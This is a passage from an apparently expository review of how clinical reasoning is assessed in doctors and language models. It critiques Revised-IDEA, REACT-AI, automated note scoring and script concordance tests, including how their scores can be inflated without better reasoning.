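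Adding "I don't know" sometimes increased the number of wrong answers. For GPT-5.2 answering directly, wrong answers rose by 3 points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on the American exam questions. When the model reasoned step by step first, they fell by 6 on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions. The OpenAI models answered only 400 questions from each set, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

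To summarise the problem, Guo and colleagues define a "humility deficit":

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent

They report that the deficit grows with model size and conclude that larger models are not becoming more humble. However, the formula makes small models look better than they are. A model that picks at random among four options has an accuracy of 25% and an abstention rate of 25%, so its deficit is zero. As models improve from that level, accuracy rises and the deficit grows unless abstention rises just as fast.

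The figures for GPT-5.2 show why the two parts need separate reporting. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but the results section gives it a rate of about 50% on the *JAMA* cases, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and less than 25% for every Gemma model. By that measure, it rejected a set of wrong diagnoses more often than those models, even though it almost never said that it didn't know.

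## Rubrics for clinical notes and case write-ups

Medical teachers usually want a score for a whole note rather than a count of one feature, such as hypotheses or hedges. They therefore use rubrics that combine several features, such as whether the writer lists more than one diagnosis, ranks them and gives reasons. One of these rubrics, Revised-IDEA, was created to give trainee doctors feedback on their notes. Researchers now also use it to compare doctors with language models.

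### Ten points for a note

When a patient enters hospital, a doctor writes an admission note. Its assessment section sums up the problem and discusses possible causes. An older rubric called IDEA divided this section into four domains but did not describe what each mark required. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) added those descriptions, in a version with a total of 10 points.

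| Domain | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that classify the problem |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, or if it names only a category such as "cardiac"; 2 if both the list and the ranking are explicit |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
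| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

The 60-year-old smoker from the earlier example has a torn aorta, and blood pressure differs between the arms. A doctor who overlooks that difference writes: "60-year-old smoker with acute, severe chest pain for one hour. Most likely a heart attack, because the patient is sweating and has a fast pulse. A clot in the lung is less likely, because oxygen is normal and the legs are not swollen."

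The summary earns four points, for "smoker", "chest pain", "for one hour" and "acute". Ranking two diagnoses earns two more. Citing the sweating and fast pulse earns two points on the lead diagnosis, and citing the normal oxygen level and normal legs earns two on the alternative. The note gets 10 out of 10, although treating this patient for a heart attack could be fatal.

A colleague who writes only "Aortic dissection, because the blood pressure differs between the arms. Scan the aorta now" gets one point, for the single finding. The note earns nothing for a summary or a differential, because it has no summary and names only one diagnosis.

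Raters can refuse credit for a diagnosis that is irrelevant to the patient's complaint, so a Revised-IDEA score is not just a count. But a heart attack is a reasonable possibility for a smoker with chest pain, so listing it can earn credit even if the diagnosis is wrong. Schaye and colleagues expected supervisors to judge accuracy as well when they gave feedback, but none of the rubric's ten points depends on accuracy.

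### What the validation covered

Four physicians at New York University (NYU) developed the rubric by scoring 90 notes and discussing their disagreements. They then scored 252 more notes by 30 trainees. On the 50 notes that three of them scored, the intraclass correlation was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had reached only 0.55 with the original IDEA rubric, but on just 15 notes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Other teachers could use the new version after 15 minutes of training.

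Scores on the four domains were less consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.53 for the whole rubric and 0.69 without the interpretive summary. Trainees averaged 3.37 of the 4 points for the summary but only 0.49 of the 2 points for explaining alternatives. The summary, which describes the patient without discussing causes, therefore accounted for nearly 60% of the average total score of 5.75.

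The physicians set the pass mark using the Hofstee method. Each named the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the method found a compromise between these limits based on how the notes scored. This gave a pass mark of 6, which 53% of the notes reached. A full summary and a ranked list are enough to pass, so a note can count as "high-quality" clinical reasoning without giving a reason for any diagnosis.

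Later studies describe Revised-IDEA as validated, but the evidence for its validity mostly concerns its content and the agreement between raters. The raters did not have the patients' full charts and did not check whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues did not test criterion validity because they had too few trainees to relate the scores to other measures of ability. Their evidence on response process came from asking teachers whether the rubric was clear, which does not show how the trainees thought as they wrote.

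### Acute or chronic, proximal or distal

The point awarded for medical terms in the summary comes from an older idea about semantic qualifiers, abstract terms that often come in opposing pairs, such as "acute" and "chronic" or "proximal" and "distal". The medical educators Lemieux and Bordage, who studied these qualifiers in the 1990s, thought that doctors organise their knowledge of diseases under them. A doctor who can translate a patient's story into such terms should therefore find it easier to recall diseases that fit.

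A review by Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*, gives an example of translating a patient's details into clinical terms. A 51-year-old woman has had difficulty breathing for 24 hours, and a stethoscope picks up sounds like popping bubbles at the base of both lungs. In the translated version, she is "middle-aged", the breathing difficulty is "dyspnea" and the sounds are "bilateral crackles".

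Bordage and Lemieux reported in 1991 that successful diagnosticians, both students and specialists, used a wider variety of these paired terms than unsuccessful ones. This made the terms attractive as a sign of good reasoning. But when Nendaz and Bordage later encouraged students to use the terms, the students used more of them and their diagnoses were no more accurate. Using the terms may accompany well-organised knowledge without producing it.

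A simple count of qualifiers could also score an expert's summary below a good student's, because the expert's may be more concise. Bordage and colleagues sorted the way people talk about a case into four types: reduced, scattered, elaborate and compiled. Reduced or scattered talk suggests missing knowledge, whereas compiled talk is a concise synthesis that could contain few qualifiers.

The 38 studies in the review by Deschênes and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud shows this translation better than written notes do, especially when students write little. A low score on a note may therefore mean only that the student didn't write the reasoning down.

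### Three instruments and 230 students

If several rubrics measure clinical reasoning, the same students should do well on all of them. Covin, Longo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, tested this with about 230 students at an American medical school who had just finished their pre-clinical courses. They scored the students' write-ups in three ways:

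- The Clinical Reasoning Task checklist lists 24 things doctors do when they work through a case, such as considering alternative diagnoses or planning follow-up. A student gets a point every time one of them appears, so considering alternatives three times earns three points.
- The Patient Note Scoring rubric has three parts: the history and examination, the differential diagnosis, and the planned tests.
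- The Summary Statement Assessment Rubric covers only the summary. It has marks for factual accuracy, narrowing the differential, transforming the information and using semantic qualifiers, plus an overall rating.

The researchers compared these scores with the Clinical Data Interpretation test, which has 72 multiple-choice questions on how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. It resembles the script concordance test but has one correct answer per question. Nearly all the students wrote up a case of shortness of breath. Sixteen of them, four from each quarter of the test's score range, also wrote up a case of memory loss, and only the memory loss notes received a Patient Note score.

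| Scores compared | Students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Task checklist and interpretation test | 229 | 0.166 |
| Summary rubric and interpretation test | 227 | 0.108 |
| Patient Note rubric and interpretation test | 16 | 0.383 |
| Task checklist and summary rubric | about 227 | 0.158 |
| Task checklist and Patient Note rubric | 16 | 0.712 |
| Summary rubric and Patient Note rubric | 16 | 0.145 |

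The task checklist had the best agreement between raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.978, but it shared less than 3% of its variation with the interpretation test (0.166² = 0.028). Raters can evidently agree almost perfectly on how many reasoning tasks a note contains even when that number is only weakly related to how well the student interprets clinical data.

The one strong correlation, 0.712, comes from only 16 notes, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.89. Note length might explain some of the correlation, because a longer note has room for more tasks, especially when repeats count, and for more of the findings that the Patient Note rubric covers.

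The weak correlations with the interpretation test do not prove that the rubrics are poor. Success on one case is a weak guide to success on the next, so a score from one write-up was unlikely to correlate strongly with a test that covers 26 symptoms. The students had also worked through the first case in small groups, so some of the ideas in a note may have come from a classmate. Neither problem explains why the task checklist and the summary rubric agreed so little, since both were used to score the same students on the same case. A teacher who switched from one to the other would often identify different students as weak.

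### Automated scoring at two institutions

Supervisors seldom have time to score notes, so Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues built programs that apply parts of Revised-IDEA to residents' notes at NYU and the University of Cincinnati (*Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, 2025). They developed the programs on 1,150 notes and tested the best ones on 247 later notes.

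The programs did not score the interpretive summary, which the researchers considered too complex for the technology they were using. Trainees in the original study had earned most of their points in that domain. The explanations of lead and alternative diagnoses share a single mark from 0 to 2, because the programs had trouble separating them.

One program scored the differential diagnosis by searching each note for names of diagnoses and for language that ranks them. A note earned 0 for fewer than two diagnoses, 2 for two diagnoses with an explicit ranking, and 1 for anything else. This program worked best at Cincinnati. At NYU, the best program was NYUTron, a small language model trained on the hospital's own notes.

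The table gives each program's accuracy on the later notes. AUROC is the probability that a program ranks a random note that deserves the mark above a random note that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The F1 score combines the share of marked notes that deserve the mark with the share of deserving notes that the program finds. AUROC and F1 scores are not comparable.

| Domain and mark | NYU | Cincinnati |
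|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis, 0 points | AUROC 0.87 | F1 0.80 |
| Differential diagnosis, 1 point | By elimination | F1 0.74 |
| Differential diagnosis, 2 points | AUROC 0.89 | F1 0.80 |
| Explanation, 2 points or fewer than 2 | AUROC 0.85 | AUROC 0.75 |

NYUTron had the most trouble identifying middle marks. On the development notes, its AUROC for identifying a differential worth one point was only 0.57, so the researchers gave that mark to any note it placed in neither of the other groups. For explanations, they stopped trying to separate 0 from 1. Human raters were more consistent, with intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.84.

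The simple rule's success shows that the differential-diagnosis domain requires little medical judgement. A resident who always added "less likely pneumonia" after the main diagnosis would usually get both points. Schaye and colleagues intend the programs for feedback, not for high-stakes decisions, but they also plan dashboards that show residents their percentage of high-quality notes alongside a target. Residents could reach the target by learning the phrases, and a language model could learn them too if developers used the rubric as a training reward.

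Changes over time are also hard to interpret. At NYU, raters gave 62% of the notes from 2020 and 2021 full marks for the differential, but only 35% of those from 2023. Either the residents wrote less complete notes or the raters became stricter, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

### The highest scores and the most errors

Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues (2024) introduced Revised-IDEA to AI research in a study of GPT-4, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*. The cases described simulated patients with common problems such as headache, cough and abdominal pain. Each case had four stages: first the complaint and vital signs, then further history, the physical examination, and test results.

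According to the hospital's press release, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), 21 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) and 18 residents each worked through one of the 20 cases, writing out and justifying their differential diagnosis at every stage. GPT-4 received the same instructions and answered all 20 cases. The table gives the results as summarised in MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

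| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Revised-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of scoring 8 to 10 | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The groups were similar in diagnostic accuracy and in how often they listed "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider. Higher rubric scores therefore accompanied more incorrect reasoning and no clear gain in accuracy. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows that a reasoner can meet Revised-IDEA's requirements and reason incorrectly in the same response.

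The percentages come from small counts. A later comparison lists 80 scored responses from GPT-4, 80 from attending physicians and 72 from residents, which implies about 11, 10 and 2 responses with incorrect reasoning. GPT-4's rate was statistically significantly higher than the residents', but each resident wrote four responses about one patient, so both of the residents' errors could have come from one resident.

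The results also don't show that the residents reasoned best, because an assessor who marks whole responses as containing an error is more likely to mark one that makes more claims. A resident who names one diagnosis and gives no reason loses points on the rubric but has little to get wrong. Counting errors per claim would remove this advantage. Comparing responses to the same stage of the same case would also show whether those with errors received lower scores.

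### Has the rubric reached its ceiling?

Two years later, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., *Science*, 2026) reported results for the same 20 cases. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses. The comparison scores come from the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 got 47 perfect scores out of 80, attending physicians 28 out of 80 and residents 16 out of 72.

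On these cases, even 80 perfect scores would not be significantly better than o1-preview's results, so the rubric can no longer show whether newer models reason better.

The instructions probably helped o1-preview's score. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, preprint) says that the model had to produce a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, all of which earn points on Revised-IDEA. The doctors also had instructions to justify their diagnoses, but a busy doctor may leave out a reason that seems obvious. Different raters also scored the doctors and o1-preview, in different years.

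A measure that depends more on medical content shows a smaller difference. Using only the first-stage information, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of doctors. Only 18 of the cases had such diagnoses, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The two outcomes for these cases were the rubric score and the share of cannot-miss diagnoses listed, so they don't show whether incorrect reasoning had become rarer since GPT-4.

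Other experiments in the *Science* study did measure accuracy. In one, o1 and two attending physicians gave diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients, and two other physicians judged them without knowing which were the model's. At arrival, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward, with more information available, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. So o1's strengths go beyond well-organised writing, but it still missed the diagnosis in about a third of patients at arrival, an error rate that its near-perfect Revised-IDEA scores do not reflect.

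In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd argues that other rubrics in the study favour long answers. The main example is a set of five patient-management cases, on which the median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors using conventional resources. One question on investigating weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items, with no deduction for unnecessary or wrong tests. In another experiment, a plan with more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, still counted as "helpful" for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

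The objection to the scoring is sound but probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write comprehensive answers and scored only 42% on the management cases. To show how much length matters, a study would have to score answers of equal length or subtract points for harmful suggestions.

Revised-IDEA is less open to this kind of padding, because a tenth diagnosis or a third supporting finding adds no points. It shares the other weakness, because no statement, however wrong, can lower the score. Harder cases might spread the models' scores out again, but a wrong note could still get full marks.

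### REACT-AI, a test still under way

A more detailed rubric might distinguish between models that all score 10 on Revised-IDEA. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published the protocol for such an instrument, REACT-AI, in September 2026. It has 13 subdomains in four domains:

- data gathering: understanding the problem, history, examination and investigations
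- interpretation: summary of the problem, differential diagnosis and justification
- management: diagnostic strategy, treatment and contingency planning
- reflection: recognising uncertainty, awareness of bias and self-directed learning

Raters mark each subdomain from 1 (minimal) to 3 (proficient) by matching the text to written descriptions. They average the marks within each domain and add the four averages, so the total runs from 4 to 12. The protocol converts this to a percentage:

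percentage = (total − 4) / 8 × 100

A response that scores 3 in every domain except reflection, where it scores 1, has a total of 10 and a percentage of 75. The total can therefore hide a complete lack of self-criticism, so the separate domain scores will matter more than the total.

The first phase compares six models, each with and without extended thinking, with medical students and five experienced clinicians on five urgent-care cases. Each model answers each case three times in each mode, which gives 180 model responses. Two trained examiners score every response without knowing its source, and judge models score the models' responses in parallel. If the judge models' scores match the examiners' well enough, the judge models alone will score 3,600 responses to 100 new cases.

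The protocol requires that agreement to reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Human raters still score any subdomain that falls short. The kappa threshold is demanding, since human raters reached only 0.56 on the original REACT rubric for doctors.

The design addresses some of the weaknesses of earlier studies. No judge model scores responses from its own developer's models, and the judges do not see a reference answer, so knowing the right diagnosis can't influence their marks, as it may have in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues. The experienced clinicians have not seen the rubric. Agha and colleagues reason that clinicians who knew the rubric gave marks for reflection would write more about their own uncertainty and biases, and so score higher without reasoning better. They plan to estimate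 this effect by comparing the clinicians' answers with those of the doctors who wrote the rubric.

The instructions may partly undo that precaution, because everyone receives the same prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning across all four domains, including reflection. A model that follows instructions closely could write a paragraph about possible biases for every patient, whether or not bias was a real danger.

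Agha and colleagues expect extended thinking to raise scores, most of all for reflection. They will also measure the share of clinically false or invented statements in each response to check whether high-scoring responses contain fewer. In the protocol, they planned to begin scoring in September 2026 and expected results in winter 2027.

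## The script concordance test

A clinical note contains only the reasoning its writer chose to record. In the script concordance test, which the Montreal medical educator Bernard Charlin and colleagues described in 2000, examinees make one small judgement at a time about how much a new finding should change a doctor's opinion of a diagnosis. The name comes from the theory that doctors remember each disease as a "script" that links it to its usual features and treatment. The test measures how closely an examinee's judgements agree with those of experienced doctors.

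### One finding and five ratings

Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) includes the case of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on the left side. In one question, the hypothesis is a brain abscess and the new finding is that she had dental work a month ago; in another, the hypothesis is a stroke and the finding is that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream. The examinee rates the effect of each finding on the hypothesis from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (certain or almost certain), where 0 means the finding makes it neither more nor less likely. Other versions are about a test or treatment that the doctor is considering.

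A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions individually, and their answers become the scoring key. The usual method is called aggregate scoring:

credit = panellists who chose the response / panellists who chose the most common response

Suppose 15 panellists answer the question about the brain abscess, and they split 8, 4 and 3.

| Rating | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
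| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The test score is the average credit over all questions, multiplied by 100. Even experts rarely score close to 100. Someone who answered this question like a randomly chosen panellist would earn an average of (8 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.375) / 15, or 0.74. Someone who picked a rating at random would average 0.375.

The guidelines in *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommend 15 panellists for important exams and report little benefit beyond 20. They also recommend questions on which the panel partly disagrees, because questions with unanimous panels do less to separate novices from experienced doctors, and very wide disagreement adds mostly noise. Panels take time to recruit, so some teachers have tried adding answers from AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance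 Test Development* (2026) advises keeping human experts as the main source of the key and using AI-assisted panels only for teaching and practice.

The test is only partly a structural metric. Nobody marks a diagnosis, and the key doesn't depend on whether the woman had a stroke. But the scorer compares every rating with the experts' ratings, so scoring requires more than the form of the answer. The key is also only opinion. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, notes that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with an external standard. If most of a panel overrated the importance of dental work, an examinee who judged it correctly would lose marks.

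The test also covers much less than a rubric such as Revised-IDEA, because examinees don't propose hypotheses, choose what to look for or explain their reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore treats it as a separate test of belief updating that can't be used to score how someone handles uncertainty in free text.

### Scores rise with training

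The most common evidence for the test's validity is that more experienced people score higher. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon et al., 2009) reported average scores of 51.6 for 70 medical students, 71.2 for 38 residents and 76.7 for 47 specialists. *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil* (Roberti, Roberti et al., 2016) reported that students at one school averaged 51.6% in the pre-clinical years and 63.4% in the clinical years.

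The difference can be much smaller. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019) gave a test to 105 students and 13 experienced general practitioners. The students averaged 64.9 and the practitioners 70.4, a gap of less than one standard deviation of the students' scores.

Some increase in scores with experience is built into the method. Experienced doctors write the key, so people with similar training will tend to agree with it, including on any shared mistaken habits. As with other comparisons of experts and novices, the increase doesn't show whether people acquire better reasoning, more knowledge or familiarity with what specialists usually say.

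Comparisons with other exams could help to separate these, but they need enough questions. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared three script concordance items with two short-answer cases in each of two subjects, with more than 500 students per subject. In cardiology, students averaged 13.5 out of 20 on the script concordance items and 11.4 on the short-answer cases. In gynaecology, the averages were 10.8 and 11.4. With so few cases, the choice of cases could easily produce such a difference.

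### What the students were thinking

A student can pick the panel's favourite rating for a bad reason. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) studied how often this happens. In the study, 209 medical students took online practice tests of 11 to 15 questions each and wrote down their reasoning before choosing each rating. Wan then compared their explanations with the reasoning of a 15-member panel.

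| Credit earned | Responses | Explanation fitted the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 sound (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | 696 sound (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | 312 faulty (99.0%) |

This is direct evidence of response-process validity, which most structural metrics lack. However, the near-perfect figures depend on one person's coding. The coding categories combined the credit a response earned with the quality of its explanation, so the coder evidently knew whether the response had earned credit. That knowledge could have biased the coding, just as seeing the answer can bias a judge model.

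One question shows how much the coding matters. A 45-year-old man has had upper abdominal pain for three days, and antacids relieve it. The panel thought this made an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) much less appropriate. Wan and colleagues report that a "significant number" of students assumed the pain was long-standing or recurrent, so they rated the endoscopy as more appropriate and got no credit. They use this question to illustrate sound reasoning that got no credit because no panellist had chosen the same rating, but they count only three such responses in the whole study. Either very few students made that assumption or the coder classed most of their explanations as faulty.

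The conditions were also favourable, because the cases were simple and the researchers had removed or rewritten questions that split the panel badly. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Power and colleagues of paediatric trainees, which did find faulty reasoning behind correct responses and sound reasoning behind poorer ones. Most importantly, the students had to justify every rating in a test that didn't count towards their results. They had little reason to use tricks, so the study can't show what students do when they want a high score and nobody asks for an explanation.

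### Answering 0 to everything

In 2013, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed an earlier test and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees. That test had a panel of only eight doctors, too few for reliable scoring, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on three published tests with panels of 16 to 42. They also simulated 100 examinees who answered each test at random.

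The table gives the scores, with z-scores in brackets. A z-score is the distance from the real examinees' average, measured in standard deviations.

| Test | Real examinees' average | All answers 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 (−0.73) | 35.8 (−2.42) |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 (−1.7) | 35.9 (−3.6) |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 (−2.2) | 42.6 (−3.4) |

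A common pass mark is two standard deviations below the average. By that standard, random guessing fails all three tests, but answering 0 throughout passes two of them. On the radiation-oncology test, answering 0 throughout scores slightly above 51.6, the average for clerks (medical students on hospital placements).

Answering 0 to every question works because 0 earned full credit on about a quarter of the questions, where it was the panel's most common answer, and partial credit on many others, where some panellists chose it. This strategy earned almost the same score on all three tests. The z-scores differ mainly because the examinees differed. Most of those who took the radiation-oncology test were clerks, whereas everyone who took the surgery test was a resident. The all-0 score would be 2.0 standard deviations below the average for the radiation-oncology residents alone, which was 71.2.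 A test is therefore especially easy to pass this way if it mixes beginners with advanced trainees and sets its pass mark from their combined scores.

Some researchers have proposed merging the ratings into a three-point scale, which would raise the scores of people who guess. Random answers on such a scale scored between 43.7 and 53.8 on the same three tests.

### A repair and its cost

Lubarsky and colleagues tried to defeat the trick by removing questions to which the panel's most common answer was 0. The full 90-question version of the radiation-oncology test had 22 such questions, which they removed one at a time.

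| Questions left with 0 as the most common answer | z-score for answering 0 throughout | Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 | −1.61 | 0.88 |
| 7 | −1.99 | 0.87 |
| 6 | −2.08 | 0.87 |
| 0 | −2.53 | 0.86 |

The strategy fails once six of these questions remain. The paper reports this limit as about 7% of the test, based on the original 90 questions, but only 74 are left after the removals, so the real share is about 8%. The limit comes from one test, and Lubarsky and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure for other tests instead of reusing this limit.

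Limiting the number of questions whose best answer is 0 barely lowers reliability, but it weakens the test's content. These questions check whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant finding, such as a detail in the history unrelated to the suspected disease. Doctors need this skill every day, and few other exams test it. The limit also makes tests harder to write. Guidelines already call for one and a half times as many questions as the test needs, because some will perform badly, and the limit would force authors to discard more.

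Examinees can also raise their scores by avoiding −2 and +2, which panels choose less often. In a study by See, Tan and Lim, this stopped working when −2 or +2 was the panel's most common answer on half of the questions.

### Would a real examinee do it?

The main reply to Lineberry's critique is that nobody has found a real examinee who answered 0 to every question. On the radiation-oncology test, clerks chose 0 for 28% of their answers and residents for 22%, compared with 29% for the panel. Examinees on the other two tests chose it 23% of the time, no more often than their panels did.

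These percentages are group averages, so a few examinees could have used the trick some of the time without it showing. The data also come from studies published before Lineberry's article, so the examinees may never have heard of the trick.

Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, a commentary on the simulation, argues that the more realistic danger is a student who answers 0 only when unsure. On the radiation-oncology test, a student who can answer 40% of the questions as well as a specialist would earn about 77 points out of 100 on those, and about 52 on the rest by answering 0. The total is 0.4 × 77 + 0.6 × 52 = 62, which is above the real examinees' average of 59.3. Guessing randomly on the unknown questions would lower the total to about 52. This rough calculation assumes that the known and unknown questions are otherwise alike, but it shows that answering 0 when unsure could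 gain someone with limited knowledge ten points. Fournier and colleagues had already warned that candidates without an opinion should not be able to default to 0. Under the scoring formula, they get the same credit for a 0 as candidates who know that the finding is irrelevant.

Custers also doubts that the repair would last, because students who take several repaired tests would learn that 0 is rarely the best answer and start avoiding it.

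Another objection is that an answer of 0 is often wrong according to probability theory. Suppose a doctor gives a stroke a probability of 60%, a brain abscess 20% and a brain tumour 20%, and a new result rules out the abscess without bearing directly on the other two. The probability of a stroke rises to 60/80, or 75%. An examinee who reasons this way would choose +1, while a panel that considers only the link between the result and strokes might choose 0. The examinee would then lose marks for considering the alternatives, which teachers want students to do.

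Custers, however, considers the scoring key the biggest problem. Aggregate scoring treats the panel's most popular answer as the best one, and the experts never have to defend it. A student who sides with a minority of the panel loses credit without learning why, even though qualified doctors gave the same answer. Custers would therefore use the test for practice and discussion but not for deciding who passes. That seems right for now, since the think-aloud results support using the test with written explanations, and the simulations show that its scores are easy to inflate without them.

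### Language models on 750 questions

The largest test of language models in this format began as *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 750 questions from ten datasets covering several specialties and countries, nine of them previously unreleased. For comparison, they had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The preprint covered four models, and the version published in *NEJM AI* later that year covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, gives these scores:

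| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice medical exams, partly because of the scoring. Even specialists lose marks when they disagree with their colleagues, and the radiation oncologists in Lambert's study averaged only 76.7, so o3's 67.8% is closer to the experts' level than it first appears. Gemini's score, at the bottom of the table, is worse than it looks, because answering 0 to every question earned about as much on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined. McCoy's collection may reward that strategy more or less than those tests did.

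The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that about 30% of the questions contained a finding that should not change the diagnosis. The models treated these findings as significant about 90% of the time. This could account for much of their shortfall. If a wrong rating on such a question earns 0.4 credit on average, these mistakes lower the score by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16, or 16 points out of 100.

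The repair for human examinees would remove most of these same questions. A test with few irrelevant findings would be harder to game, but it would not show the models' clearest weakness. On McCoy's questions, however, a developer could probably raise a model's score just by telling it that 0 is often the best answer, which would not make it any better at recognising irrelevant findings.

McCoy and colleagues plausibly interpret the extreme ratings as overconfidence, but the test doesn't measure calibration, because nobody states a probability or learns the patient's diagnosis. The labels on the scale also vary. In Lubarsky's example +2 means "certain or almost certain", while in the think-aloud study it means "much more likely". A finding that raises the probability of a disease from 5% to 30% should be rated +2 under the second wording but not the first. Some of the models' extreme ratings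 could therefore come from reading the scale differently from the panel. The difference in wording can't explain the mistakes on irrelevant findings, since 0 means no change in both versions.

The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent improvements in AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* similarly suggests that training models to reason step by step may encourage them to commit too early. The scores in the table only partly support this, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, beat three of the four reasoning models but lost to o3.

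### Newer models in emergency cases

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and scores for newer ones on McCoy's questions do not appear to be public. McCoy is helping to build a set of medical benchmarks that will include the test, but in May 2026 the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* still listed that part as "Coming soon".

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest substitute, a benchmark of 787 questions based on 194 real emergency cases. Each case presents findings in the order they became available, and the model rates their effect on competing diagnoses from −2 to +2. Two emergency physicians rated every step, and a third settled their disagreements, so the answer key has one rating per question instead of the spread of ratings from a large panel. The paper's current version includes GPT-5.2 and Claude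 Sonnet 4.5.

Mehandru and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement in proportion to its size. Answering +2 when the physicians chose +1 is penalised a quarter as much as answering +2 when they chose −2. Aggregate scoring ignores distance, so +2 would earn nothing in either case if no panellist had chosen it. Kappa values can't be compared with McCoy's percentages, even though the numbers look similar.

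| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.652 |

Extended reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, but it made Claude significantly worse at ranking the diagnoses as the case developed. The older o4-mini had the highest kappa of the eight models tested, 0.691.

It's hard to say how far these results fall short of a doctor's. The two physicians chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and the paper gives no weighted kappa for them. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77, while the best model's rankings correlated with the agreed key at 0.63. That suggests a real gap, but the first figure compares two individuals, and the second compares a model with a key those physicians helped write.

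The newer models use the 0 rating differently. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave a nonzero rating 323 times and Claude 737 times. Their kappas were nearly the same, so models with similar overall agreement can still differ greatly in how they treat a finding that may not matter.

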